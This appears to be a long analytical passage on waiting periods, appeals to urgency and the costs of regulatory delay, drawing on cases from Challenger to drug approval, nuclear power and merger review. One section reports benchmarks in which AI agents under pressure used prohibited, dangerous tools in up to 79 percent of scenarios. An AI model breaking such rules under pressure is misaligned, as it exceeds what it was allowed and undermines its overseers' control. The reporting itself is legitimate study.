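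Natural disasters are a better test of whether emergency powers themselves harm democracy, because leaders cannot cause them. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, finds that democratic decline is linked to emergencies that leaders declare over domestic, man-made events, but not to natural disasters. This suggests that emergency powers alone seldom ruin a democracy, and that they are dangerous mainly when the leader has opponents to use them against or the crisis is political.

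Bjørnskov and colleagues examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, or about 13 percent, as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common in autocracies, and after political turmoil than after natural disasters. The rest complied with the constitution, though a lawful declaration can still be unnecessary.

Making emergencies harder to declare may reduce their overuse, but only in some cases. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that countries where declaring an emergency is easier declare more of them over natural disasters, but no more of them over political turmoil. Procedural hurdles apparently deter governments that could manage without emergency powers, but do little to deter those that believe their survival is at stake. Governments can also avoid the declaration altogether. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used a long series of presidential orders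 that amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

*Worth the Sacrifice?* (Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues, 2020) compared how far governments violated democratic standards in the first months of Covid-19 with how many of their people died, and found no relationship. Violations such as press censorship might be justified if they saved lives, but the comparison provides no evidence that they did. Death counts were unreliable at that stage, however, and a finding of no overall relationship can hide benefits in particular countries.

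### The night before Challenger

Urgency can also put pressure on the reviewers. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, the forecast for Florida was unusually cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that the cold would make the rubber O-rings sealing the joints between rocket segments too stiff to work. On a conference call with NASA, the company recommended not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

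NASA had already postponed the launch several times. One of its managers said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation against launching, and another asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour to talk privately. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

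The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for President Reagan, concluded that Thiokol's managers dropped their objection to the launch at NASA's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection. The commission also described a programme under pressure to fly more often than its staff and spare parts allowed.

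Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that the rocket was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove it would fail. They couldn't, because they had little data on cold launches. Time pressure is especially effective when it shifts the burden of proof onto reviewers, because the decision then goes ahead if they need another week to establish a danger.

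The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had followed the rules. She had begun her research expecting to find that they had knowingly broken them to meet a schedule. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on flight after flight since 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided it was within an acceptable margin, and used that decision as the starting point for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". By 1986, NASA's managers believed the risk was acceptable, and Thiokol's hurried charts did not meet the standard of evidence that everybody on the call was used to.

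Vaughan's account weakens the case for blaming the urgency of a single evening, because people had made the most important mistakes years earlier and without rushing. She thought schedule pressure still mattered, but that it had become part of how people at NASA reasoned, so nobody needed to apply it openly. The commission's account implies that reviewers needed protection from the customer, and Vaughan's that they also needed an outsider to question what they had come to accept.

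On either account, waiting would have done little harm. Thiokol had asked NASA to wait for a warmer day, and the mission did not have to fly on that one. Some of the schedule pressure at NASA persisted. Before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, managers had received a screensaver that counted down to a deadline for the space station, much like the clock in Boeing's conference room during the development of the 737 MAX.

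### Invented emergencies

A fraudster who phones a bank customer invents a deadline. In a common version, he pretends to work for the bank's security department and says that criminals are emptying the customer's account. He claims the only way to save the money is to move it immediately to a "safe" account, which is his own. A customer who hung up and called the bank would discover the fraud in minutes.

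Britain calls this authorised push payment fraud, because the victims make the payments themselves. They lost about £450 million in 2024. British bank transfers usually arrive within seconds, and fraudsters often move the money on before anyone can recover it.

Before 30 October 2024, a British bank had to carry out or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. Since then, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold a payment for up to three further business days while it contacts the customer or the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless the law forbids this, and cover any interest or charges the customer incurs as a result.

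This lets the bank judge the emergency instead of the customer. The fraudster can still persuade the customer to hurry, but he can't persuade the bank, which has seen many similar calls. Most payments go through as quickly as before, and if the bank wrongly holds a payment for a house, the buyer loses a few days at worst, though that could put the purchase at risk. Nobody can yet separate the effect of the holds from that of a rule introduced three weeks earlier, which makes banks refund most victims and so gives them a strong reason to use the holds.

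Politicians have a similar incentive. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* argues that leaders who would gain power in a crisis have a reason to invite one. Unlike a bank, which can phone its customer and ask what the caller said, voters usually have to rely on the government for the facts about a threat.

### "If we wait, a rival will get there first"

People who make the race argument claim that a decision is urgent because of what somebody else will do. The argument can be decisive when it is true, since waiting achieves little if a rival is likely to cause the same harm anyway. But it is hard to check because rivals hide their progress.

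The argument that a rival might get there first justifies skipping a review only if the delay would change who is first, being first matters, and the rival will go ahead whatever the developer does. A developer with a six-month lead that waits sixty days still has a four-month lead. If the rival has to wait sixty days too, the lead doesn't change.

In January 1950, President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of the government's main scientific advisers on atomic energy. He did so partly because he feared the Soviet Union might build it first. This fear was reasonable, as Soviet physicists had been working on a design since at least 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

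A few years later, American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap". Intelligence estimates had projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, analysts estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The air force, whose estimates had been among the highest, was also asking for more missiles. John F. Kennedy had used the gap in his presidential campaign.

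A race can end without the participants slowing down. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that the Germans were far from building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

The same claim is common in AI. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the plan recommended removing regulations that slowed developers. Leading companies benefit from this argument because it supports lighter rules, and companies behind them benefit because it supports subsidies. Their interest in the argument doesn't make it false. China has capable AI developers, and they would not stop because an American company did.

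Independent estimates of the rival's position would be good evidence for the claim, particularly from people who wouldn't gain from a high estimate. The claimant's other behaviour is also evidence. A company that feared a rival would spend heavily to stop that rival from stealing its work, and would welcome a delay that bound them both. If it opposes a shared delay as strongly as a unilateral one, it is probably worried about the delay itself rather than the rival.

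### AI agents and deadlines

AI models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and their users set them deadlines. *PropensityBench* (2025), by researchers at Scale AI, the University of Maryland and elsewhere, tested whether pressure makes such agents more likely to break rules. The researchers gave each agent a task and two simulated tools. The permitted tool kept failing, while the other would finish the task but was prohibited by the instructions as dangerous. The researchers then increased the pressure step by step.

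On average, the agents chose the forbidden tool in about 19 percent of scenarios without pressure and about 47 percent under the highest pressure. Rates varied widely between models, from about 10 percent for the best to 79 percent for the worst. A tight deadline was only one of six kinds of pressure in the test, which also included threats such as losing money or resources, so the averages don't isolate the effect of time pressure.

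*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, released in December 2025, used performance targets instead of deadlines. Twelve models broke the rules at rates ranging from 1 to 71 percent of cases. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both tests, and an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. The difference between models is the more lasting finding, because it means developers can train a model to give in to pressure less often.

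Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It tells Claude to be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority, and often to treat them as a reason to report a concern. It also says that the moment just before a destructive action is generally when stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay. Because waiting can waste a lot of time, it encourages Claude to keep working on other parts of the task and to make its choices easy to reverse. Only tests can show how far a given model follows this guidance.

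### When there really is no time

11 September 2001 was Ben Sliney's first day as national operations manager at the FAA's command centre. After hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, he ordered all civilian aircraft over the United States, more than 4,000 of them, to land, without waiting for permission. Nobody knew how many other hijackers were in the air, and thousands of people could have died while a committee met.

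A fast procedure can still keep most of the scrutiny. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration granted it three weeks later. The agency had still required a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers, and it put the results before outside experts at a public meeting. Pfizer, which wanted to act quickly, had no say in whether the emergency justified doing so. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use.

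Accepting claims of urgency can be right even if most of them are false. Suppose one decision in ten is a real emergency, and people claim urgency in all of these and in a fifth of the rest. Out of 100 decisions, 10 claims will be true and 18 false, so 36 percent of the claims are true. If rejecting a true claim does ten times as much harm as accepting a false one, an overseer should accept any claim with more than a 9 percent chance of being true, and so should accept all 28.

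An overseer should demand more certainty that a claim of urgency is true when acting without review is more dangerous than waiting. If letting a false claim through does ten times as much harm as blocking a true one, the overseer should be at least 91 percent sure. The Challenger launch was close to this case. Sliney's order was close to the opposite case, where blocking a true claim does more harm, because the aircraft could take off again a few days later.

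## What does delay cost?

Grounding every civilian aircraft on 11 September 2001 delayed most passengers by a few days. A patient who has to wait for a new medicine may die before it arrives, so much of the research on the harm caused by delay concerns drugs.

### Drug lag

In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it in the United States. Until then, they only had to show that it was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse an application. The new law also removed that limit. Critics later complained of a *drug lag*, meaning that new medicines reached American patients later than patients in other countries.

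Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 drug law. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of drugs with a new active chemical to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of such drugs already available. This relationship predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced only about 16. Using demand for drugs to measure their value, Peltzman estimated that consumers lost far more from effective drugs that never appeared than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. The estimated net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

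The prediction is based on only fifteen years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In Peltzman's model, market conditions caused this earlier fall, but the recovery it predicts never came. Companies may instead have run out of easy discoveries.

Britain provides a check, because British companies faced the same scientific difficulties without the American law. The United States got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. That is a 54 percent fall relative to Britain, while Peltzman's model gives a 66 percent shortfall for the same years. Much of the decline therefore seems to have had American causes, though the baseline covers only two years.

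Peltzman treated drug safety separately, so the figure of 5 to 10 percent leaves out any injuries the law prevented, which could be substantial. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of European babies. But the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law, so the case is weak evidence that the new law was necessary.

Later critics have added other comparisons. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy piece, compares drugs before and after 1962, drugs in the United States and abroad, and approved uses of drugs with "off-label" uses, which doctors may prescribe for even though the FDA has not approved them. The third comparison is the least convincing, because a drug prescribed off-label has already passed a safety review for another use.

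A 1985 article from the Cato Institute, which favours less regulation, reports that developing a drug took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by 1976. Much of the extra time went into trials, so the delay also produced evidence.

FDA drug reviews became faster after Congress introduced deadlines in 1992. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 years to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. This comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, which Carpenter and colleagues linked to the deadlines.

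Suppose a review delays a new drug by a month. The disease it treats kills 10,000 people a month, and the drug would prevent a fifth of the deaths among those who take it. If it eventually reaches half of the patients, it would save 1,000 lives a month. The delay would lead to about 1,000 more deaths even if few patients would have taken the drug in its first month, because every later stage of its spread also comes a month late.

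Now suppose that one such treatment in twenty is dangerous and would kill 30,000 people before doctors noticed. Approving a treatment immediately would cause 1,500 deaths on average, while delaying it by a month would cause 950. An extra month of review is worthwhile only if it has at least a 63 percent chance of exposing a dangerous treatment.

### A vaccine in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine eleven months later. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken about four years.

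Most of the time savings came from running steps in parallel. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech combined the usual phases of human testing into one continuous study, and some animal studies ran alongside the first human trials. Companies also manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, which risked wasting money but didn't endanger anyone. The US government took on much of that financial risk by backing six vaccines, only three of which had American authorisation by the spring of 2021.

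Regulators kept the large randomised trial but shortened long-term follow-up. For emergency use, the FDA asked companies to follow at least half of the volunteers for two months after their last dose, compared with about six months for full approval.

The shorter follow-up probably missed very little. In the spring of 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated, doctors noticed that the vaccine occasionally caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial, and a side effect that occurs in one person in 50,000 would probably not have appeared in a group that size, however long researchers watched.

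Waiting another four months for Covid-19 vaccines would have led to many more deaths. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, an average of 1.2 million a month. *Peltzman Revisited* describes the net benefits of accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 as unprecedented.

Other treatments would be harder to speed up this much. Researchers had already studied related coronaviruses, and the virus spread so fast that within months enough volunteers had caught it to show whether the vaccine worked. A trial of a drug for a disease that develops over ten years cannot show whether the drug works that quickly, whatever the budget.

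### Nuclear power and the coal burned instead

American nuclear plants became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, who found that reactors under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and completed afterwards typically cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

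Regulation was clearly one reason nuclear plants became more expensive to build. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants, so workers had to tear out what they had finished. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 estimate that regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176 percent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

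Other estimates attribute a smaller share of the cost increase to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. New safety rules required more of this work, but so did poor planning, and the cost accounts don't separate the two.

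They give a more precise breakdown for the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. They attribute roughly 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. Another 30 percent came from research and redesign, some of which also had safety aims, and the rest from workers becoming less productive for other reasons. IFP applies the 30 percent to whole plants, but the building's direct costs made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in the 1970s and 1980s.

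Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled the difference between a well-run plant of the 1980s, which took 72 months to build, and a typical one, which took 98. Rework accounted for 48 percent of the extra cost. In the model, the regulator caused 36 percent of the rework, designers and managers 43 percent, and subcontractors 21 percent. Rework caused by the regulator therefore accounts for about 17 percent of the whole overrun. But these shares depend on how skilled the builders are assumed to be, and the model attributes to the regulator any rework that the builders' assumed failings don't explain.

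Builders did better in France, which completed a long series of similar reactors in about 65 to 90 months each, and in South Korea, which cut its costs by about half over 25 years, partly by repeating a standard design. The United States had many competing designs, so its builders could learn less from one plant to the next. The evidence supports a large role for regulation, especially for rules that changed during construction, but doesn't establish its exact share. The 2025 executive order on nuclear licensing also directed regulators to set clearer limits on design changes during construction, according to Pielke.

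American utilities mostly burned coal instead, and coal-fired generation almost doubled between 1973 and 1990. The reactor in Forsyth and colleagues' model would produce about 8 terawatt-hours a year if it ran 80 percent of the time. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour. At that rate, replacing the reactor with coal for the extra 26 months would kill about 425 people. If regulation caused 30 percent of the delay, it would account for about 130 of those deaths.

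A full account would also subtract the accidents the rules prevented, which nobody can count, and add the effect of plants that utilities never built because of the cost. That effect could be much larger than that of finishing one plant late.

### Who counts when the stakes are extinction

Delay harms people who are already alive, such as those who die while waiting for a drug or from breathing coal smoke. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about the losses from delay both for people alive today and for everyone who might ever live, and the results of the two calculations are very different.

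In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that humanity could settle a cluster of galaxies with about 10 trillion stars, and 10 billion people could live around each star. On these assumptions, every second of delay loses the potential for more than 10 trillion lives. This looks like an overwhelming argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, whereas extinction would lose all of them. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a person who counts every future life equally should accept a delay of 10 million years, one percent of that future, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

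Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead considers only people who are now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure most of what kills them. In the simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone immediately. If the chance of that is *x*, launching it raises life expectancy when

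(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

That model offers only a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The best time to wait, in years, is

*t* = (1 / *r*) × ln [ *p* (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

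Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year. The formula gives a wait of about three years. In the first year, safety work removes 4 percentage points of risk, which is more than the 2.5 percent chance that an average person dies while waiting. After three years the risk is about 10 percent, and another year would remove only 2 points, so waiting longer is not worthwhile. If the risk starts at 5 percent instead, even the first year of waiting is not worthwhile.

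The papers differ because they count different people. With a year's delay, someone alive today loses about one fortieth of their chance of reaching the longer life, while a billion-year future loses one part in a billion. To be worthwhile, a year of waiting has to remove about two percentage points of risk if only existing people count, but only one ten-millionth of a percentage point if all future people count.

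Bostrom already argued in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more weight on speed, so he has not simply changed sides. Counting future people does not always favour delay either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model shows that a slower pace can increase the total risk if the world is already dangerous.

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom also suggests a pause in many cases. He favors moving quickly until the AI system exists, then waiting for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn more about the system's safety once they can study it directly. In a version of the analysis with safety tests, the best policy is to launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails, which a fixed delay doesn't allow.

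In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the choice of whom to count in Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Häggström points out that many people care about future generations and would refuse a large risk of death in exchange for a very long life. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. The defence given in the paper's online discussion is that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complex ethical view, and that studying the parts separately is useful.

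This defence is reasonable for an academic exercise, but it also means that the 97 percent figure is not a recommendation. Few people would accept killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, yet by the same arithmetic this would be an improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

### How others respond to a delay

A delay may also change what competitors and companies do, and one fear is that a rival will catch up. American nuclear output has been flat for two decades while China's has grown by almost 800 percent, and Pielke expects that China could overtake American capacity within another decade. But this shift took many years, and slow approvals were only one reason for it.

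Even a short delay could erase an AI developer's lead. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, and estimates of the US lead over China are also in months. Developers avoid this problem if they all wait together, and one that waits alone can limit its losses by resuming work when a competitor catches up.

Companies may also move their work somewhere with weaker rules. After 1962, American drug companies increasingly introduced new drugs abroad first. They could not export drugs that the FDA had not approved, so they built factories in other countries.

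Moving abroad did not free drug companies from the American rules altogether. Peltzman notes that most new drugs in Britain came from companies with large sales in the United States. If a drug wasn't worth developing without American customers, the American law could keep it out of Britain too. Companies therefore find it harder to escape a rule that applies wherever they sell than one that applies only where they work. Such a rule is little help if the danger can cross borders without a sale, as an engineered virus could.

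People may also hurry to act before a rule applies to them, as investors did when they feared that money market funds would block withdrawals. Some of the best evidence comes from forests. The US Endangered Species Act may prevent landowners from cutting down trees that house the rare red-cockaded woodpecker, but they are free to cut them before the birds move in. Protecting one colony could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

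*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. Owners of plots near known woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that expected habitat rules brought land development forward by about a year.

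Landowners do not always respond this way. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s. During that decade, officials proposed halving the area that owners had to protect for each colony, and from 1995 owners who agreed to protect their existing woodpeckers could avoid further restrictions. These changes may have removed much of the reason to cut early. Still, Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, who cut down mature pines after officials said they were mapping the woodpeckers' habitat.

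A slow approval process can protect established companies from new competitors. *Peltzman Revisited* examines generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other companies may sell after a patent expires. When regulators made approval easier in 2017, significantly more companies entered the market and prices fell. Makers of existing drugs had presumably benefited from the slower process. Easier entry also reduced the incentive to invent new drugs, but consumers gained overall.

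Even a short wait can be harder for newcomers to afford than for established companies. A start-up with enough cash for six months would spend a third of it during a sixty-day wait, while a large company could rely on revenue from its other products. Regulators can exempt small companies, though some may then stay small to keep the exemption. A fixed wait is still less of a barrier than a queue, because it doesn't get longer when more companies apply.

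### Short waits and open-ended ones

Most of this evidence concerns delays with no fixed end. Peltzman studied a law that removed a 180-day limit and required new evidence, and American reactor builders faced rules that could change during construction. We can learn little from either case about a sixty-day wait that a company knows about in advance.

Suppose a utility has spent $10 billion on a nearly finished plant and pays 4 percent interest. A sixty-day delay costs about $66 million in interest, and a 26-month delay costs about $870 million. If the builder knows when the wait will end, it can schedule other work for its crews. Otherwise it has to keep paying them or risk losing them to another project.

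Rushing should also be a smaller problem with a sixty-day wait, because a company that doesn't hurry loses at most sixty days, while landowners near the woodpeckers might have lost the use of their timber indefinitely.

But even a short wait can do harm. In the earlier example, sixty days without the treatment would lead to about 2,000 deaths. A delay of a few days can be harmful when the change is a repair, as it was for Compound's users and is for anyone who postpones a security fix. Short waits also add up. A project with a sixty-day wait at each of ten stages will finish about twenty months late.

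Waiting periods can also last longer than planned. Bostrom warns that officials might keep extending a brief pause in AI development, because postponing a frightening decision once more seems easier than making it. An automatic end date makes this less likely, though legislators could still change it.

Bostrom's 2026 models come closest to describing a short, planned pause before a dangerous release, and their results often support one. But those results depend on an assumed rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured for superintelligence. The studies of drugs and reactors measured actual losses, but from delays that were much longer and harder to predict.

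## What should happen when the clock runs out or an emergency comes?

A rule that makes companies wait sixty days might delay them for a year or hardly restrain them at all, depending on its details. Lawmakers have to decide what starts the clock, what stops it, who may shorten or extend the wait, and what a company may do in the meantime. They also have to choose the *default at expiry*, which is what happens if the reviewer has said nothing when the time is up. Either the company may then go ahead, or it must keep waiting. Three American laws made these choices differently:

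| | New drugs, 1938 to 1962 | New chemicals since 2016 | Large mergers since 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| What stops or restarts the clock | The reviewer asks for more data | The applicant agrees to a pause | The reviewer asks for more data |
| Default at expiry | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| What the company may do meanwhile | Give the drug to doctors for testing | Make small amounts for research | Plan the merger, but not combine the businesses |

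### Thalidomide and automatic approval

In 1937, an untested medicine killed 107 Americans, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. If the agency didn't act within sixty days, a deadline it could extend to 180, the company could start selling.

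In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in about two dozen countries. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who received the file, had been at the agency for only a month, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her recollection that her supervisors had called the application "a very easy one".

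Kelsey thought Merrell's evidence of safety was inadequate. The FDA could restart the clock when it needed more information, and her requests restarted it several times, according to the agency's historian, John Swann, in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). In early 1961 she read a British report of nerve damage in patients and asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, eighteen months after filing it.

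If Kelsey had let the first sixty days run out, thalidomide could have gone on sale a year before anyone announced its link to birth defects. Her requests kept the drug off the market until the evidence arrived from countries that had approved it. But she had to keep finding reasons to restart the clock, and a busier or more trusting reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing.

The wait also applied only to sales. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'* explains that the 1938 law let companies distribute unapproved drugs for testing with little oversight. Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors, and FDA staff later had to track down the remaining tablets. Some American babies were born with the defects.

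Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. The new law still gave the FDA 180 days to review an application, but a drug now stayed off the market until the agency approved it. The law also required companies to submit their plans for human trials before starting the trials, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*.

### What happens when reviewers fall behind

The default matters most when reviewers have more work than they can finish. Suppose 100 applications arrive every sixty days, five of them for dangerous products, and reviewers have time to examine 60 chosen at random. If the law allows the other 40 products to be sold when the waiting period ends, about two dangerous ones will go on sale. If it holds them back, about 38 safe products will be delayed. Holding them back is better if releasing a dangerous product does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a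 safe one.

However, the 40 unexamined applications stay in the queue. If applications keep arriving at the same rate, about 240 will be waiting after a year, and a new applicant will wait about eight months for a reviewer to start, despite the sixty-day rule.

Until 2016, a company could manufacture a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. That year, Congress required the EPA to make a formal finding on every new chemical before anyone could manufacture it. The EPA had made such findings for about 20 percent of submissions, so it now had to make about five times as many. Its funding for this work stayed roughly level for six years.

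GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that between 2017 and 2022 the EPA typically finished less than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days. Depending on the year, 53 to 90 percent took more than 180 days. In June 2022, the division that reviews new chemicals had two specialists in human health risks.

The EPA said it had missed almost no deadlines, because applicants had nearly always agreed to suspend the clock. Suspensions are officially voluntary, but an applicant who refuses probably risks a decision based on incomplete evidence. In January 2026, 307 of 446 pending notices were more than a year old, according to the American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), which counts more kinds of submission, puts the backlog at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January.

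Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review leaves people exposed to the older ones for longer. An environmental group replied that the law's purpose is thorough evaluation, and that companies could speed it up by sending complete information. The EPA's analysis of 94 reviews partly supports the group, since missing or late information had forced staff to redo assessments, which could add months. GAO measured how long the reviews took but not how many dangerous chemicals they stopped, so its audit can't show whether the stricter default made people safer.

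### Thirty days to examine a merger

Merger law has kept the more permissive default and has a much shorter queue. Before 1976, companies could merge before regulators had time to object, and undoing a merger was difficult. Stapp (2019) recounts in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the government's challenge to one natural gas company's purchase of a potential rival lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

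The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then wait 30 days. The clock starts when both companies have filed a complete notification. If officials later find that an important document was missing, they can treat the waiting period as if it never began, which gives companies a strong reason to submit everything at the start.

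An agency with doubts about a merger can send a *second request* for documents and data. The companies must then comply and wait another 30 days. According to the FTC, the agency can get more time only if the companies agree. When the wait ends, they may merge unless a court stops them.

Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The agencies issued second requests in 41 cases, or 2.1 percent of those eligible. A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return* calculates that about 90 percent of deals went through without even a preliminary investigation. The 30-day waiting period therefore mainly identifies the few mergers that need a longer review, which took about eight months in some cases in late 2025, according to Akin (2026).

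The agencies can also end the wait early if the companies ask. They granted 76 percent of such requests in fiscal 2020, none in 2023 and 29 percent in 2025. The statutory period was 30 days throughout, so a company's actual wait depended heavily on officials' discretion.

Companies must not start combining their businesses during the wait. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million after two of them allegedly took control of the third's daily operations before the wait ended. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) says the waiting requirement has no exceptions. But Congress set a shorter wait of 15 days for bankruptcy sales, in which a struggling business may soon run out of money. A bankruptcy is easy to verify, so nobody has to judge a company's claim that its deal is urgent.

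### Mergers that nobody had to report

Thomas Wollmann, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested whether the law makes much difference when the agencies question so few mergers. He studied the effects of a change in 2001, when Congress raised the reporting threshold from $10 million to $50 million. Notifications fell by 70 percent.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared mergers that no longer had to be reported with larger ones that still did. It also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to raise prices, with other mergers. Among the newly exempt mergers, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Neither other small mergers nor large mergers between competitors rose in the same way.

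The change did not make any harmful merger legal, because the act "does not affect legality, only reportability" (Wollmann, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*). Competitors had apparently avoided some small mergers because they expected regulators to examine them. So a review that seldom blocks anything can still prevent harmful actions, and a count of blocked mergers understates its effect.

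Stapp objects that the study shows more mergers but not more harm. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they had the same industry code, but these codes are often much broader than real markets. In 52 of 80 price-fixing cases, the code covered at least 100 times as much business as the conspiracy affected.

Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* has since found evidence of harm in one industry, kidney dialysis. Mergers below the threshold almost completely escaped enforcement, and the quality of care fell, as measured by rates of hospitalization and death. Dialysis clinics compete for patients locally, so even a small merger can leave a town with one provider. The result may not apply to industries with national markets.

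Exempt companies no longer had to notify regulators or wait, so these studies can't separate the effect of notice from the effect of waiting. Notice alone might deter many harmful mergers. But without a wait, regulators who received a notice might again have to undo a merger.

### Making emergency powers harder to renew

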